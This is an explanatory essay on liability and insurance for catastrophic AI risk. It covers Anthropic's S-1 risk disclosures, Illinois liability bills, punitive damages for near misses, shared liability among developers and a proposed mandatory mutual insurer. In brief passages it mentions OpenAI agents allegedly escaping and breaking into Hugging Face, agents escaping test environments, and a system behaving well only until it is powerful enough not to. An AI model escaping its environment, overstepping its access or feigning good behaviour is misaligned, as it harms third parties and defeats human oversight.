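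In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic discloses that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also says its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

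These warnings are weaker evidence than they look. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly. But the warning about insurance is consistent with what insurers and brokers say.

The same filing describes a voting structure that limits how much pressure shareholders could apply. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share that carries no right to profits, while a trust with no financial stake in the company will elect most of the board. Shareholders who lost money in a disaster could sell their shares, but they couldn't easily replace the people in charge.

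A shortage of insurance doesn't necessarily make a rich developer careless. If Anthropic has to pay most of a $1.5 billion settlement itself, it bears more of the loss than it would with full cover, though the public loses the inspections an insurer might have made. Developers can also pass losses on to others. CSIS notes that AI companies' contracts limit what they owe the businesses that use their models, and that those businesses pass some of the risk to consumers.

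Insurers can stop an activity if nobody may do it uninsured. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil. But a frontier AI developer can start training a model without insurance, so an insurer who thinks the plan is reckless can refuse to cover it but can't stop it.

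### What developers could owe

An insurer covers only what a court might order its customer to pay, so the strength of liability law limits what insurance can achieve. In Illinois in 2026, a bill called SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for very large disasters if they hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported it. A developer that met the reporting requirement and was careless but not reckless would have owed nothing, so insurers would have had almost nothing to cover for the worst accidents. In July, Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits.

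The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do almost the opposite of SB 3444 by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Strict liability suits AI better than negligence in one respect, because nobody yet knows what reasonable care looks like in training a new kind of system. Under negligence, a court might accept whatever the rest of the industry was doing. A strictly liable developer would have to use its own knowledge to decide which precautions were worth taking, and would gain less by hiding how an accident happened. But as the table of assets showed, strict liability works only if the company can pay for all or nearly all of the harm.

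California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a much smaller accident, a break-in at Hugging Face that the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI can surely afford to pay for the damage its agents did, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise. But the damage was probably so small that paying for it would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. The break-in matters more as a warning that the next escape could be worse, and ordinary damages don't account for that risk.

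### Making companies pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that if a disaster would be too big for any company to pay for, courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that come from the same kind of failure.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1 million chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. At $10 million a life, the expected cost of the large disaster is $10 million. To make the developer account for this cost in advance, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million.

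If a court responded to a real accident by adding damages for the risk of a larger disaster, the developer would face the expected cost of that disaster while there was still time to prevent it. The court could also use the accident as evidence. But if the model had a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone, the court would have to add $80 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay.

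American courts also couldn't award even $10 billion in most cases, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. For an award that large to stand, the smaller accident would usually have to cause more than $1 billion of harm. Trout adds that juries would have to guess how strongly one accident predicts another, so their awards might vary widely, and a company might get a more reliable return from spending on good lawyers than on safety research.

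Weil's rule would give developers a reason to hide near misses, as would a bond that a company forfeits for every escape. The rule would work better with a separate penalty for concealment, set higher than the punitive damages for an accident that the company reported promptly.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one can't. He borrows the idea from the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. If one developer caused $200 billion of harm and could pay only $100 billion, the other developers would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to the risk it poses.

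If one rival's share is 40%, it would owe $40 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, the rival's expected loss from another developer's carelessness is $400 million a year, which gives it good reason to send inspectors. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for controlling AI that none of them could profit from alone. He would exempt them from antitrust law, which normally discourages agreements between rivals. They could also form a joint insurance company, as many of the largest American law firms have.

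The scheme needn't make the responsible company less careful. Friedman says the cleanest way to ensure this is for its rivals to pay only after it has run out of money, so that it still loses everything it has. But he thinks it might be better to save some developers from collapse, because their staff and technology could otherwise go to less scrupulous companies. Rivals might instead cover the costs above a fixed sum and treat the money as a loan. But a developer that knew its rivals would have to rescue it would have less reason to avoid an accident.

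Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These all measure size, so a large developer with excellent safeguards would owe more than a small reckless one, and could reduce its share only by shrinking. Trout found the same fault in the nuclear fees. A formula that included the results of safety inspections would be better, though developers would argue over the scores.

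Even if the developers pooled their money, they could cover only part of the cost of the worst disasters. If they could raise $1.5 trillion between them, that would be less than a tenth of what the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States.

A shared loss might not end the race between developers either. In the race model described earlier, a disaster already hurts every team equally, and the teams still cut safety because each wants to win. Shared liability would bring companies closer to that situation, since all of them would lose money when one caused a disaster. It would help only if the companies used their common interest to make agreements they could enforce. The nuclear companies managed this, but they weren't racing each other to build something that might make the winner enormously rich. Foreign developers might also stay outside the scheme and take business from those inside it.

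### A mandatory mutual insurer

Trout would create the joint insurer by law. He wants the leading developers to buy cover for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally from a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would bar a developer from using a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to that developer alone, because the developer would just be paying itself.

Trout argues against a broad requirement to insure all AI accidents. Markets already discourage many small accidents, and competing insurers might win customers by charging too little and asking few questions. A single specialised insurer could afford to hire experts, and it would gain from any safety research that reduced the risk for all its members. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk, so he may benefit if AI regulation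 relies more on insurance. But his proposal would give the main role to a mutual insurer, and he did most of the research before he joined the company.

Putting more money at stake through the mutual wouldn't help much. Commercial cover stops at about $20 billion, and Anthropic already has more than six times that to lose. Trout thinks judgment-proofness is a smaller problem for the largest developers than competition and overconfidence. If the mutual covered their losses for low premiums, it could make them less careful.

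Insurance's main benefit might be to correct developers' belief factor (b). Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a disaster, and get 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. If 2% is right, four of them might hold back while the most optimistic goes ahead, thinking the danger is a quarter of its true size. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize. An insurer that had seen all five estimates would know that this developer was the outlier and could charge it accordingly.

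The insurer would still have to price coverage for a disaster that has never happened. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes the lack of historical data as the core difficulty and notes that some writers doubt whether insurers can ever price the risks of frontier AI.

Trout's earlier paper, which proposed that the government act as the insurer, describes a way to collect estimates without waiting for accidents. The government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of particular disasters. Each expert would also predict the others' answers. Experts would be rewarded for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. This encourages honesty because people who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do.

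Developers would want to report low risks to keep their fees down, so the government would leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The developer could then affect only its rivals' fees, which it would rather raise. Trout would fine developers for colluding. But the survey would still reward experts for giving answers that turn out to be more common than expected, and nobody could check those answers against the truth. If most of the experts made the same mistake, the fee would be wrong too. The survey might still be better than leaving each company to rely on its own opinion.

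Trout would also let the developers help to choose the safety research that their fees paid for. The government would add more money to a project with many contributors than to one with a single backer. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

(√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = 16

If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The developers are few enough that they could agree to contribute to each other's pet projects, so this would need policing as well.

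A mutual would have the same weakness as the nuclear industry's inspectors, because the companies it checked would own it. Its members would all like lower premiums, and if they all wanted to build more powerful models quickly, none would have much reason to vote for stricter rules. Giving board seats to the government and to people with no stake in AI would help.

The mutual's premiums, like the price of a catastrophe bond, couldn't reflect the risk of extinction, but its rules might reduce that risk. Trout expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to help prevent extinction to the extent that both have the same causes. Precautions that keep AI agents inside their test environment probably help with both. It is less clear that precautions against smaller catastrophes would help with a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

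The mutual's greatest power would be to refuse cover. If the law barred developers from training or using frontier models without insurance, a refusal would stop the work, as it stopped the tankers. An inspector who found a serious fault would no longer have to persuade the managers who stood to profit from ignoring it. The developer could appeal, and the government might be tempted to let it carry on uninsured if it feared that a foreign rival would get ahead.
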